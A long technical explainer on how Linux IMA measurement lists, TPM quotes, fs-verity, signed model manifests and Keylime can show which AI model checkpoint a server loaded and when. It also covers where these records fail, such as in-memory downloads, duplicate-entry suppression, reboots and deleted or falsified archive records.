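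Direct I/O bypasses the kernel's file cache, and some programs use it to load large files faster. The hashing function in Zohar and Hall's *ima_crypto.c* returns an error for a file opened this way, without reading it. The measurement code still adds an entry, with an ordinary template hash but zeros for the file digest, so the entry shows that a program opened the file but not what the file contained. According to the IMA documentation, however, IMA reads the whole file unless the rule includes `permit_directio`. A company whose loader uses direct I/O should test it on its own kernel and check the resulting entry.

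Downloading straight into memory is the worst case. The server receives the 160 GB from a storage service over the network and passes them to the graphics processors without creating a file. The measurement function ignores anything that is not a regular file, so the list includes the server program but not A or B. No policy rule can fix this. The company has to make the server save the checkpoint to a file first, or rely on the server program to check the digests itself. If the company relies on the program, the auditor has to trust it, but can at least identify it from the list.

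### Python code

Much of the code around a model is in Python, and changing one line can alter the prompt or load a different checkpoint. Python is an interpreter, a program that reads other programs as text and carries them out. The kernel measures both the script and the interpreter if someone starts the script directly with `./serve.py`, but it measures only the interpreter if they type `python serve.py`, because Python then opens the script as data. Nicholas Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois, described this result on the linux-integrity mailing list after experiments with Keylime.

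The modules that the script imports are also data, except for compiled libraries, which the kernel measures when it maps them as executable code. Under a policy that covers only programs, the list could therefore identify the numerical libraries precisely but omit the company's own code.

Linux 6.14 added a way to close this gap. The kernel's `execveat` call normally starts a program. With the new `AT_EXECVE_CHECK` flag it only answers whether the kernel would allow the file to run. An interpreter that uses it works as follows:

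1. It opens the script.
2. It asks the kernel about the open file, using the flag.
3. IMA measures the script as if someone were running it directly, provided that a rule for programs covers it.
4. The interpreter receives the answer and decides whether to continue.

Sassu and Zohar wrote the IMA part, which leaves enforcement to the interpreter. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024) recommends that interpreters make this call for every file that contains code, and gives Python on servers as an example of where it matters. An interpreter that never makes the call gets no measurement, even on Linux 6.14. As Sassu told Wang, developers have to extend all the interpreters.

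Code can also reach an interpreter without a file to measure, as when `python -c` takes it as a command-line option. The process setting `SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE` is meant to make interpreters refuse such code, but that also works only if the interpreter checks the setting.

A rule that measures every file read by account 990 covers scripts and modules without requiring any support from Python. Wang suspected that measuring file reads would be unmanageable and unbearably slow. That worry is fair on a general-purpose machine, but less so on a server where one account reads the same few thousand files at every start.

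Python often reads a compiled copy of a module instead of its source, and by default that copy includes the source file's timestamp. Two servers with identical source code can therefore have different digests in their lists. The company can avoid this by compiling the modules once and distributing the results to every server.

### Containers

A container packages a program with its libraries and settings but uses the host's kernel. IMA on the host can therefore measure the files that containers open, and it adds all the measurements to the same list. Most files inside a container appear through overlayfs, a file system that puts a writable layer on top of read-only ones.

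Keylime's demonstration policy excludes overlayfs, with the comment that "when containers are used we almost always want to ignore them". This suits host monitoring, since container images change often and each new one adds thousands of digests. But it leaves a model audit without measurements of the inference server, its Python code and any checkpoint inside the image. The kernel can handle overlayfs. Sailer and colleagues' code checks whether the underlying file has changed, and measures it again if it has or if the kernel can't determine whether it has.

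Operators often keep large checkpoints outside the image and mount them into the container from a directory on the host's disk. The files stay on the disk's own file system, so an overlayfs exclusion does not affect them and a rule with the partition's identifier still works. If A is inside the image, root may well own its files, and the `fowner=1500` rule would then miss them.

A container image's digest identifies the whole package, whereas the digests in the IMA list identify individual files after unpacking. The same difference applies to models that come as packages. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's ModelPack specification (CNCF, 2025) covers packaging, distributing and running models in cloud-native environments. A company that approves a model by its package digest also has to keep the digests of the unpacked files, or the auditor will have nothing to compare with the list.

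### Settings that are not files

The same weights can behave quite differently with other settings, and many settings never pass through the file-opening hook.

Adapters are the easiest to get into the list. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves, and it normally comes as a file. IMA treats it like any other file, so the main risk is that it sits outside the directory the rules cover. If an adapter is missed, all eight of A's digests would still be correct even though the model gave different answers. If the server accepts adapters over the network while running and never saves them, the list won't show them.

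A system prompt may be stored in a text file, in a database, or in code on another machine that adds the prompt to each request. Only the text file produces a useful entry. A database file changes all the time, so its digest would not identify the prompt even if a rule covered the file.

IMA records the program that runs but not its command-line options or environment variables (named values that a program receives when it starts). It therefore doesn't record the option `--model /models/b` itself, though it may record the model's files when the program opens them. An option that sets how random the model's answers are leaves no trace. IMA's `KEXEC_CMDLINE` rule covers only the command-line options for a new kernel during a kexec restart. Its `CRITICAL_DATA` rule covers data inside the kernel, such as the SELinux policy, and ordinary programs can't use it to submit their own settings.

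On many Linux systems, a program called systemd starts the inference server with options and environment variables from a settings file. Systemd reads that file as root, so the `tcb` policy adds the file's digest to the list, which indirectly records those settings. Root can still start the server by hand with other options, or put temporary settings in `/run`, which is usually on tmpfs and therefore excluded.

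Settings that the server fetches from another machine have the same problem as weights that it downloads into memory. To cover all of these cases, the server can collect its final settings from every source at start-up, write them to a new file in a measured directory, close the file, and reopen it for reading. If the settings change later, it writes another file. IMA then records a digest for each version, and the company keeps the files because the auditor can't work out the settings from the digests. This relies on the server to record its settings accurately. The list identifies the server's code, so an auditor can at least check whether that code does what the company claims.

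### Eighty seconds before the first answer

The kernel has to hash all 160 GB of A before the server can read it, which takes 80 seconds at an assumed 2 GB per second. The server then reads the files. If the machine has enough free memory, the server can read the kernel's cached copy. Otherwise, all the files have to be read from disk again.

Zohar and Hall's code reads a file in order and by default hashes one memory page, usually 4 KiB, at a time. It can't split one file between several processor cores, so a single 160 GB file would take 80 seconds. But A has eight files, and the kernel locks each file separately while measuring it, so a server that opens all eight at once could finish in about 10 seconds if the disk can supply 16 GB per second.

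The kernel caches each file's measurement, so reopening an unchanged file takes almost no time. A reboot clears the cache, and a new copy of the same checkpoint has to be measured as a new file. Eighty seconds hardly matters for a server that runs for weeks, but it matters more for a company that starts extra servers whenever demand rises, because customers are waiting.

### Checking blocks with fs-verity

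fs-verity avoids the separate pass by calculating the digest in advance. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* describes it as a tree of hashes, also called a Merkle tree. The deployment script turns on fs-verity for a file, and the kernel divides the file into blocks, usually of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes). It hashes each block with SHA-256. Since 128 of the 32-byte digests fit in a block, the kernel packs them into new blocks, hashes those, and continues until only one block is left. The hash of that last block is the root hash.

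If each of A's files is 20 GB, the tree for one file looks like this:

| Level | Blocks | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The file's data | 4,882,813 | 20 GB |
| First level of hashes | 38,147 | 156 MB |
| Second level | 299 | 1.2 MB |
| Third level | 3 | 12 KB |
| Top | 1 | 4 KB |

The four levels of hashes take about 157 MB per file, or roughly 1.3 GB for the whole checkpoint, less than 1% of its size.

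When the server reads a block, the kernel hashes it and compares the result with the digest in the first level of the tree. It then checks that part of the first level against the second, and so on up to the root, but it can stop when it reaches a part it has already checked. If a block doesn't match, the read fails. IMA can get the file's digest from fs-verity in constant time, so a 20 GB file takes no longer than a 20-byte one.

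Building the fs-verity tree still means reading and hashing the whole file once, during deployment, and the kernel hashes each block again as the server loads it. The documentation's main argument for fs-verity is that a program may need only a small part of a large file, as with Android apps. This doesn't help a server that loads all of A, but the server can start loading immediately, and the hashing is spread over the whole load. If eight machines share one model and each reads only its own part of a file, the documentation's argument applies too.

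For an audit trail, the bigger advantage is that the file becomes read-only. No program can open it for writing after the measurement, and the kernel rejects blocks that have changed on disk. Root can still delete the file and put another in its place, but the replacement has its own measurement.

#### Why the digest is different

The fs-verity digest of A's first file is the hash of a short record that contains the root hash, the file's size, the hash function, the block size and an optional extra value called a salt. It differs from both the root hash and the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest. fs-verity hashes this record because a root hash alone is ambiguous. Someone could make a small file out of the tree's top block, and it would have the same root hash as the 20 GB file. The kernel also fills up the last block with zeros, so files of slightly different lengths could have the same root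 hash.

The same file has a different fs-verity digest if the block size or salt changes. For an evaluator's report to match the list, either the evaluator has to publish the fs-verity digests and these settings, or the company has to show which ordinary digest corresponds to each fs-verity digest.

#### Turning it on

The policy needs a rule such as:

`measure func=FILE_CHECK fowner=1500 digest_type=verity template=ima-ngv2`

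The `ima-ngv2` format marks the digest as an fs-verity digest, so a verifier doesn't compare it with ordinary file digests. The rule also works for files opened for direct I/O, because IMA doesn't have to read them. However, fs-verity makes the kernel fall back to normal reads for those files, so the loader loses the speed benefit of direct I/O.

fs-verity works on three file systems: ext4, f2fs and btrfs. The list is still the same in a newer revision, the Linux kernel documentation's *fsverity.rst*. That leaves out tmpfs, network file systems and XFS, a common choice for large disks. A copy of a file also loses the protection, so the deployment script has to turn it on again on every server.

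If someone forgets that step, the measurement list may have no entry for the file. The IMA documentation describes an entry with zeros, and a comment in the Linux kernel's *ima_api.c* also mentions zeros, but the code around the comment returns an error that makes IMA stop before it adds an entry. The server still reads the file normally. A copy of B without fs-verity would then leave only a message in the audit log. A second, ordinary rule further down wouldn't help, because the kernel stops at the first rule that matches. The company can add an appraisal rule that refuses such files, or have the deployment script check each file before the server starts.

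### From eight digests to one checkpoint

Even when everything works, the list contains eight digests and no mention of "checkpoint A". A manifest connects the digests to that name by listing the model's files with the digest of each.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a format for this called OpenSSF Model Signing. It covers weights, configuration files, datasets and tokenizers, the files that define how a model divides text into pieces. One digital signature protects the whole manifest, so nobody can remove a file from it or replace a digest without invalidating the signature. The signature is in a separate file, so the model's files don't change. OpenSSF plans an optional section for extra information, which could hold the name of an evaluation report.

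Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes signing models with self-signed certificates, certificates from a public or private authority, or Sigstore, which lets people sign under an online identity without managing a long-term key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announces version 1.0 of the signing software, explains that anyone checking a model must state whose signature they expect. Otherwise, a valid signature from a stranger would pass.

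IBM already signs its Granite models this way, but its *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change. It also tells users that, before verifying the signature, they should check that they have not added, removed or modified any files.

The signing software checks files in a directory, which is not the same as checking what a server loaded. For that, an auditor has to compare the manifest with the measurement list:

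1. Check the manifest's signature and the signer's identity.
2. Take the eight weights digests from the manifest and look for each of them in the list.
3. Look for other digests under the model's paths, and find out what they belong to.
4. Do the same for the settings and adapters.

Suppose the list has seven of A's digests and, in place of the third, one from B's manifest. The auditor can immediately identify the wrong file as one of B's. Without B's manifest, they would know only that an unknown file was there, so the company should keep manifests for every checkpoint it has deployed.

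The comparison fails if the two lists use different hash functions. The model-signing format typically uses SHA-256, but the sample list in Keylime's documentation has SHA-1 file digests. An administrator can set IMA to use SHA-256 with the start-up option `ima_hash=sha256`. If the server uses fs-verity, the company needs a second signed list with the fs-verity digests.

A signature shows who vouched for a set of files, and may show nothing more. If the company signs both A and B on the day it finishes training them, both signatures are valid, but neither shows that anyone tested the model. Keylime's documentation notes that signatures on individual files also do not prevent someone from replacing a file and its signature with an older version. To answer the customer's question, the most useful signature on A's manifest would be the evaluator's, made when the test ended.

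## What an entry says about which model ran and when

Suppose that the kernel is honest, the policy covers the right files, and an auditor finds A's digests in a list that matches its quote. It is tempting to conclude that the server ran A. But that conclusion combines five claims:

1. The kernel hashed files with A's contents.
2. A program opened them.
3. A program read them in full.
4. The server loaded the weights into its accelerators, the graphics processors or similar chips that do the model's calculations.
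5. The loaded model answered requests.

An IMA entry supports only the first two, and the second is vague because the entry doesn't name the program. A backup tool running under the server's account would leave the same entry as the server.

The third claim can fail because IMA acts when a program opens a file and does not track what the program reads afterwards. A tool that lists the layers in a checkpoint may need only the first few kilobytes of each file. A server can also open all eight files, run out of memory halfway through loading them, and stop.

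The fourth claim is harder to establish because the server copies the weights from ordinary memory to the accelerators, and IMA has no hook for that step. Many servers also convert the weights to a less precise number format on the way, so the bytes in the accelerators would not match A's digests even if someone could hash them. The fifth claim requires other records that connect a request to a server, because a standby server can keep a model loaded for days without receiving a request.

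A missing entry can prove more than one that is present. Suppose the server starts on 1 March, and a quote on 9 March covers a list whose only weight digests are A's. If the policy would have recorded any opening of B's files, no program opened them during those nine days. The server could still have downloaded B straight into memory without opening a file. This argument works well until the server first switches models.

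### Why A's return leaves no entry

On 10 March the company copies B's files over A's in `/models/current`, and on 14 March it copies A's files back. The server restarts its program each time, but the machine does not reboot.

| Date | What the server opens | New entries for weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A | 8 |
| 10 March | B | 8 |
| 14 March | A again | 0 |

The last row is zero because the kernel avoids repeating work in two ways. First, it keeps a note in memory for each file it has measured. In the code by Sailer and colleagues, if the note is still valid when a program opens the file again, the kernel neither hashes the file nor adds an entry. The note becomes invalid when a program changes the file, and a new file has no note, so copying A back makes the kernel hash all 160 GB again.

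The kernel then makes the second check, looking for the entry's template hash in a table of those already recorded before it adds the entry. If it finds a match, the code by Hallyn and colleagues labels it `hash_exists` and stops without extending the PCR. A's files have the same contents and paths as on 1 March, so their template hashes match, and the kernel discards the result after spending 80 seconds hashing A.

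The final list has 16 entries for weights. The list would be the same if the server had never gone back to A, or if it had switched between A and B every night for a month. An auditor who assumes the latest entries describe the current model will conclude that B is still running.

The duplicate check was stricter in 2004, when Sailer and colleagues looked only at a file's contents, so a copy under another name got no new entry. They wanted to keep the list manageable, and recording a program every time it ran would have made it much longer without showing a verifier any new code. That makes sense for checking whether a machine has ever run something bad, but an audit trail also has to show when the machine stopped running it.

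According to the IMA documentation, most files on a long-lived machine will eventually have entries, leaving a verifier little or nothing new to process. This is a drawback for a model server, because once the list includes both A and B, the company can switch between them without adding an entry for the auditor to see.

### The 2025 exchange about restored software

Wang (2025), the University of Illinois researcher who tested Python scripts with Keylime, raised the same problem for ordinary programs. Wang's first message, on 13 February, questioned the advice that a verifier need not recheck earlier entries, and described two ways to bypass the list.

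In the first, an attacker runs a program from a directory that Keylime's policy ignores, then moves it elsewhere on the same file system. A move does not create a new file, so the kernel's note remains valid and the program gets no entry under its new path. IMA's developers replied that they make no guarantees about paths, because they care about what a process reads, not where it came from.

Model deployments often move files too. Suppose a script downloads B to `/models/staging` on 9 March, checks its digests there, and moves the files to `/models/current` the next day. The check creates the entries on 9 March, under the staging path. When the server opens the files on 10 March, that normally adds no entries, so an auditor who searches only for paths under `/models/current` will not find B.

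In Wang's second case, an administrator replaces a vulnerable program with a patched version, and an attacker later puts the old version back. Mimi Zohar, IMA's maintainer, answered that an update normally creates a new file, which the kernel measures at first access. Wang replied that in a test, the list had one entry for the vulnerable version and one for the update, and restoring the vulnerable version at the same path did not add a third, whether or not the restored program was a new file.

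Zohar and Wang were both right. The kernel measures the new file, as Zohar expected, but the duplicate check then drops the entry. Wang's test is the A-B-A example with a program instead of a checkpoint.

Zohar mentioned two earlier ideas for making the kernel remeasure files after a configurable time. One, which she marked as obsolete, was to go through all the notes and reset them. The other was to timestamp each note so that the kernel could check at the next access whether it had expired. Nobody had submitted patches for either, and she said she would welcome some. IMA's developers also agreed that they still needed a good way to detect rollbacks, perhaps by adding a measurement for outdated programs.

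If the notes expired, the kernel would hash A again, but the duplicate check would still discard the entry, so the company would have needed changes to both kernel mechanisms.

### What the kernel can do now

Linux already had an option, `IMA_DISABLE_HTABLE`, to turn off the duplicate check. Sugandhi (2021), a Microsoft developer, first wanted it for data inside the kernel, such as a security setting that changes and then changes back. Sugandhi explains that with the check on, after a value goes from v1 to v2 and back to v1, a verifier wrongly concludes that it is still v2. Zohar wrote in *support for duplicate measurement of integrity critical data* that the simplest method was to disable the check's hash table altogether, which also affects files.

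The option is off by default in the current Linux kernel configuration, and an administrator can turn it on only by building a kernel with it. With the option on, A's return in the example would add eight entries, because copying the files back had invalidated the notes. But if the company keeps A and B in separate directories and changes only the server's `--model` option, A's files do not change, so their notes may still be valid and the kernel may skip the files before it reaches the duplicate check.

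The opposite error is also possible. Sugandhi lists several other causes of repeated entries, including the kernel dropping a file's record from memory to free space. A second set of entries for A could therefore mean that the company restored A, or only that the kernel had dropped its records of A.

File systems can also cause misleading entries. Frederick Lawler, an engineer at Cloudflare, reported in February 2026 that IMA was measuring some files unnecessarily on XFS, because XFS no longer reported changes in the way IMA relied on. This wastes time, up to 80 seconds for A. It doesn't affect the list when the duplicate check is on, but when the check is off, it could add entries for a deployment that never happened. According to the Linux kernel's change history, Zohar added a fallback in March for detecting changes, but IMA still treats a file as changed if the file system supports neither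 method.

Linux 7.2 added another way to get repeated entries, with its feature for moving old entries out of kernel memory. By default, the kernel keeps the digests of those entries so it can still detect duplicates. The Linux kernel documentation's *IMA Measurements Export and Delete* describes a start-up option, `ima_flush_htable`, that deletes the digests too. If the company exports and deletes the list after switching to B, switching back to A can then produce new entries, provided the kernel measures the files again. The option works only when the administrator exports the whole list and then confirms its deletion.

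The change history from October 2025 to 4 August 2026 has no patch for timed re-measurement. One of the latest patches makes the kernel invalidate a file's note as soon as a program asks to shorten the file. This closes a gap in detecting file changes but does not help with rollbacks.

IMA's audit mode gives a partial answer without a special kernel. Audit messages do not pass through the duplicate check, which is in the code that extends the PCR, so an `audit` rule for the weights would record A's digests again on 14 March, with the time, in the system's audit log. This log can help expose an operator's carelessness, but a dishonest operator with root access could edit it.

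### Dating an entry with two quotes

IMA entries have no timestamps, but a verifier can date them with its own clock. Suppose it requests a quote from the server every hour on 10 March:

| | Request sent | Reply received | Weights covered by the quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quote | 09:00:00 | 09:00:02 | A |
| Second quote | 10:00:00 | 10:00:03 | A and B |

The TPM must have signed each quote between the request and the reply, because the signature includes the verifier's random number. B's entries are not in the first quote, so the kernel extended them after the TPM signed it, and therefore after 09:00:00. They are in the second quote, so the kernel extended them before 10:00:03. If the verifier sends request i at time s_i and receives the reply at r_i, then for an entry that first appears in quote 2:

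s_1 < time of the entry < r_2

The interval is an hour and three seconds. It starts at the sending time, 09:00:00, rather than when the reply arrived, because the TPM could have signed immediately and the kernel could have recorded B while the reply was on its way.

The kernel records a file before passing it to a program. So if the policy covers every program that might read B, no program on this server read any of B from a measured file before 09:00:00. By 10:00:03, a program had asked to open B. That program might have been a checksum tool, so the server could have started using B much later.

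The calculation also works only for the first time the kernel records a file. It can't show when the server stopped using B, because IMA adds no entry when a program closes a file. Quotes from 12 March will show that A and B had both been on the server by then, but not which one it was using, even if quotes were taken every second.

In September, the auditor also has to trust the times that the verifier wrote down in March, and their reliability depends on how the company stored them. A TPM 2.0 quote allows a rough check because it includes a reading from the chip's clock, which counts milliseconds while the chip has power. The clock doesn't record the date, but if the verifier's records put two quotes an hour apart and their clock readings are three days apart, someone has changed the records or the clock.

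### Reboots between quotes

Now suppose the company uses B for only one night and reboots the machine for each switch. At 18:00 the verifier gets a quote that covers a list with only A. At 19:00 the machine reboots and loads B, and at 07:00 it reboots again and loads A. The 08:00 quote also covers a list with only A. Both quotes are genuine, but neither shows that B ran for the twelve hours in between.

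This attack led Sailer and colleagues to propose their reboot counter. They also considered whether the counter would run out. The TPM standard of the time required counters to be able to increase every five seconds for seven years.

TPM 2.0 makes reboots easier to detect because every quote includes a reset count, which goes up each time the TPM starts afresh after a reboot. If the count was 41 at 18:00 and the machine rebooted twice overnight, the count will be 43 at 08:00. This shows that two lists began between the quotes, and the verifier has received only the second. With some attestation keys, the TPM hides the true count by adding a fixed secret number to it, but the difference is still two.

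The TPM also keeps a restart count, which goes up when the machine starts after saving the TPM's state, as it does before hibernation. Some of these start-ups clear the PCRs without changing the reset count, so the auditor has to compare both counts. If the chip and both counts are the same for the two quotes, and the second list begins with the entire first list, then the second list includes everything the kernel recorded between the quotes.

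Different counts prove there is a gap, but not what the server loaded during it. To prove that, the company needs a quote from each period between reboots. Any entries added after the last quote are lost when the machine goes down. The company can request one more quote just before a planned reboot, but not before a crash.

### Making the switch visible

A reboot can hide a switch if nobody checks the counts, but it can also make the switch easy to see. If the company reboots the machine for every deployment and gets a quote each time, it has three separate lists, with A in the first, B in the second and A again in the third. A quote from 12 March covers a list with B's weights and no others, so an auditor can rule out A as long as the policy covers every place the server loads weights from. The auditor can also treat two checkpoints in one list as a breach of the company's rule to reboot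 for every deployment.

This requires no new software, but it takes time. If rebooting, hashing and loading take ten minutes in total, and the company restarts 50 of its 1,000 servers at a time, a full switch takes 200 minutes with 5% of the servers unavailable. Creating a fresh virtual machine for each deployment avoids most of the waiting, because the old one can keep handling requests until the new one is ready. But each virtual machine usually has its own virtual TPM with its own counts. An auditor can't tell from those counts whether another virtual machine existed, so they need a complete list of the virtual machines.

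An easier method is to copy the checkpoint into a new directory for each deployment, such as `/models/deploy-0003`. The template hash covers the path, so returning to A produces eight new entries even on a standard kernel. The script has to copy the files rather than move or link them, because a moved or linked file keeps its old note. The server also has to open them under the new path rather than through a link called `current`. This method requires another copy and another 80 seconds of hashing, and it still doesn't show when the server stopped using B.

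For that, the server program itself has to record when it loads and unloads a model. There is a precedent in the 2004 prototype, where programs could ask the kernel to measure a file by writing to a special file. Sailer and colleagues changed the `bash` shell to do this for every script it ran, which added 60 to 70 entries when a desktop machine started. Today's IMA has no such request for ordinary programs, but a server can get the same effect with small files, much as it can record its settings:

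1. The server reads all of A's files, computes their digests as it reads, and copies the weights to the accelerators.
2. It writes a file that contains the word "loaded", A's digests and a serial number, in a directory that the policy covers.
3. It closes the file and reopens it for reading, so the kernel adds an entry.
4. It starts to accept requests.
5. Before it removes A, it stops accepting requests and records "unloaded" in the same way.

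The serial number is essential because without it, the second "loaded A" file could have the same contents and path as the first, and the duplicate check would discard its entry. The company must also keep the files.

The server could instead extend a different PCR directly and keep its own list. It should not use PCR 10, because every later replay of IMA's list would then fail. It should also avoid PCRs 16 and 23, which software can reset on an ordinary PC or server. Small files are simpler, and they put the model's events in the same ordered list as everything else.

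These events address the third and fourth claims, which IMA alone can't, but only if the server program records them accurately. A faulty or malicious program could record A while loading B. As with the settings file, the auditor has to check the program's code. Sailer and colleagues' scheme depends on the same condition. If the program crashes, it won't record an "unloaded" event, and the auditor will have to treat the time until the next "loaded" event as uncertain.

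More frequent quotes make all these dates more precise. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* tested periodic quotes with Keylime, which could detect a forbidden file in under a second and then revoke the server's network and disk keys. *TPM-Attest* (2026), which proposes TPM checks to catch cheating in Linux games, reports repeat checks in under three seconds for both its own system and Keylime. A quote per minute is therefore practical for one server, but 1,000 servers would produce 1.44 million quotes a day to check and store.

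| Method | Shows A's return | Shows when B's use ended | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reboot or new virtual machine | Yes | Roughly, from quotes | Downtime or spare capacity |
| Kernel without the duplicate check | Only if the kernel measures A again | No | A special kernel and misleading extra entries |
| New directory each time | Yes | No | Another copy and 80 seconds of hashing |
| Load and unload events | Yes | Yes | Changes to the server program, which the auditor must trust |
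| More frequent quotes alone | No | No | Network traffic and storage |

For a company that controls its server program, recording load and unload events, with a quote every few minutes, is the best trade-off. The list for March would then read "loaded A", "unloaded A", "loaded B", "unloaded B" and "loaded A", in that order. The quotes would show that B was loaded on 10 March and unloaded on 14 March. If the customer's request on 12 March went to this server, the answer came from B, which the evaluator had not tested.

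## Collecting, judging and keeping the lists of many servers

A company with 1,000 servers needs software to request the quotes, check the lists and keep the evidence until someone asks for it. Keylime, which began as a research project at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, handles the requests and checks. Red Hat includes it in its Linux distribution, and SUSE (2025) publishes a guide to running it on SUSE Linux Micro. Keylime's *Additional Reading* lists a 2021 MIT News story about its deployment in IBM's cloud.

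### From registration to verdict

As Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues explain in *PRA-TLS* (2026), Keylime has four parts:

| Part | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | On every server | Reads the measurement list and gets quotes from the TPM |
| Registrar | On Keylime's own server | Records which TPM keys belong to each agent |
| Verifier | On Keylime's own server | Checks the quotes and lists |
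| Tenant | On the administrator's command line | Manages the servers that Keylime checks |

When an agent first starts, it sends the registrar two public keys. The endorsement key identifies the TPM chip and usually comes with a certificate from the manufacturer. The attestation key signs quotes. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (Narayanan, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) explains that Keylime has a list of manufacturers' certificates and accepts only TPMs certified by one of those manufacturers.

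The administrator then enrols the server with the verifier and supplies a file of reference values, which Keylime calls a runtime policy. This file determines what the verifier accepts and is separate from the server's IMA policy, which determines what the kernel records.

From then on, the verifier regularly sends the agent a random number and the numbers of the PCRs to quote. It checks the returned quote, replays the list, and looks up each file digest in the runtime policy. According to Keylime's monitoring guide, a server fails if its list contains a file that the policy doesn't cover. The verifier can then warn other machines. In the test described in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud*, the warned machines cut their encrypted connections to the failed server within about three seconds.

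### Where approved digests come from

The quickest way to write a runtime policy is to copy the digests from a running server. But if an intruder has replaced a program on that server, the company will approve the replacement. Keylime's guide therefore advises administrators to build the policy in a secure, isolated environment. A newer edition of the guide describes the helper scripts for this as a starting point, not a complete solution.

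Keylime also has a tool, `keylime-policy`, that produces what its documentation calls "golden" hashes, the digests of files in their original state. It can take them from local or remote collections of Linux software packages, combine several sources, and sign the result.

The packages cover the operating system. The company has to add its own server program, Python code and settings to the runtime policy, along with the checkpoints' digests from their manifests. If someone forgets to add B before 10 March, every server that loads B will fail. That could be useful, because adding B to the policy then approves it for production. The company could require the evaluator to sign a checkpoint's manifest before anyone adds the checkpoint.

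### Why an ordinary update raises an alarm

Suppose the operating system automatically installs a security fix for an encryption library overnight. The inference server restarts and opens the new library, and the kernel records a digest that nobody has approved. The verifier correctly reports that the file is not on the approved list, but there has been no attack. If all 1,000 servers install the fix, the company has 1,000 false alarms by morning and could easily overlook one server that also has an intruder's program.

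False alarms do more harm when the response is automatic. If a failed check cuts a server off within three seconds, a routine update that triggers false alarms could take the whole service down. Keylime's *Attestation Security* counts making the verifier fail a healthy machine as a successful attack, partly because this could set off further failures across the network.

Margie Ruffin and five colleagues from the University of Illinois and IBM studied these problems in *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice*, a paper at a June 2025 conference on dependable systems (dblp, *55th DSN 2025*, 2025). According to Sasaki and colleagues, Ruffin's team showed by experiment that unexpected operating system updates made machines fail attestation. The team also found five weaknesses that could let an attacker avoid detection. Dynamically generating policies, so that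 the approved digests keep up with the software, reduces these problems.

Sasaki and colleagues object that this approach still depends on continuous online monitoring. For an audit trail that is less of a drawback, since the company needs regular quotes anyway to date the entries. The number of false alarms depends largely on whether the company or the software supplier decides when updates happen. A company can take control in four steps:

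1. It turns off automatic updates and copies new packages to its own repository.
2. It computes the digests of the files in those packages and adds them to the runtime policy.
3. It lets the servers install the packages.
4. It removes the old digests once the last server has updated.

The fourth step can cause false alarms. A server that opened the old library keeps the library's entry in its list until it reboots. If the verifier compares the whole list with the shortened policy, the server fails the check even though it has the new library. A verifier that checks only new entries avoids this, but it will usually miss an attacker who restores the old library, because the kernel doesn't record the same file twice. Rebooting each server after its update solves both problems.

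The tools still leave much of this work to the administrator. Sturmann and Peters (2025), in *Toward usable open source remote attestation for cloud and edge*, write that remote attestation still needs policy generation, understandable results and a way to handle system updates before it is practical.

### Why a verdict is not a record

Keylime normally shows an administrator whether a server is acceptable now. Red Hat's *Keylime's durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) calls this an "instant verdict". After each verdict, the verifier overwrites the quote and list it checked, so by September it no longer has those from 12 March.

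Saving the verdicts would help only a little. For the server in the example, the line "server 417 passed at 14:30 on 12 March" means that every file the verifier checked was in the runtime policy at the time. If the company had approved both A and B, the server could have passed with either. The auditor would also have to trust that the verifier worked properly and that nobody had edited the line since.

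Engineers at Red Hat and IBM proposed durable attestation to solve this. The company keeps everything the verifier used, so that someone else can repeat the check later and see whether they get the same result. The archive has three parts:

| Record | Contents | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation record | Quote, random number, measurement list and start-up log | The TPM's signature |
| Registration record | Endorsement key, its certificate and attestation key | The registrar's signature and a transparency log |
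| Runtime policy | Approved digests | The approver's signature and a transparency log |

A transparency log is a public or shared log that people can only add to, and whose operator cannot change old entries unnoticed.

### What a dishonest collector can do

Red Hat argues that people can rely on the attestation records without trusting whoever collects them. If the collector changes a line in a list, the list no longer matches the quote, and changing the quote invalidates its signature. If the collector replaces a record with a copy of an earlier one, the same random number appears twice and the reading from the TPM's clock is out of order.

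This is a good argument about altered records, but it doesn't cover deleted ones. Suppose someone deletes every record from 10 to 14 March. If server 417 did not reboot, the auditor loses only the dates, because the list in the 15 March record still contains B's entries. But if the server rebooted for each switch, B's entries were only in the deleted records, and the TPM's reset count shows only that a list is missing.

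Records can also go missing because of a network fault, a crashed agent or a full disk, and the gap looks the same as a deliberate one. The company should log every request it sends, including those that get no reply. It can also put a digest of each day's records in the transparency log. If anyone deletes a record later, the remaining ones won't match that digest.

The verifier should keep collecting a server's list after that server fails a check. If it stops until an administrator has dealt with the failure, the archive will be missing the period an auditor most wants to examine.

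The auditor can date a quote because an outside machine chose the random number and noted the time. A server that chose its own numbers could produce a week's worth of quotes in advance, and only the TPM's clock would show that they were made too close together. Red Hat also suggests that a company that doesn't need an instant verdict could drop the verifier and let servers record their own data, but for this purpose that would be a mistake.

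### Why the link between chip and key needs trust

A valid signature on a quote shows that someone used a particular attestation key, but not which chip holds that key. The TPM's designers kept this key separate from the endorsement key for privacy, so that a signature would not automatically reveal the chip's identity.

The registrar establishes the link with a challenge. It encrypts a secret so that a chip can decrypt it only if it holds both the endorsement key and the attestation key. A correct answer from the agent proves to the registrar that both keys are in the same chip. But an auditor who sees the saved answer later can't be sure, because the registrar had the secret and could have written the answer itself.

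A dishonest registrar could therefore record a key made by ordinary software as server 417's attestation key. Whoever held that key could sign any PCR value, so every record that relied on this registration would be worthless. This is why Red Hat wants registrations in a transparency log. If someone discovers a false registration, the log helps the company work out which records are affected, but it can't prevent false registrations.

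This link can fail even when the registrar is honest. A Keylime flaw from November 2025 let an attacker overwrite a server's identity by registering a different TPM under its identifier, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). An auditor can see that the key changed if the archive keeps all registrations with their dates, but not if it keeps only the current one.

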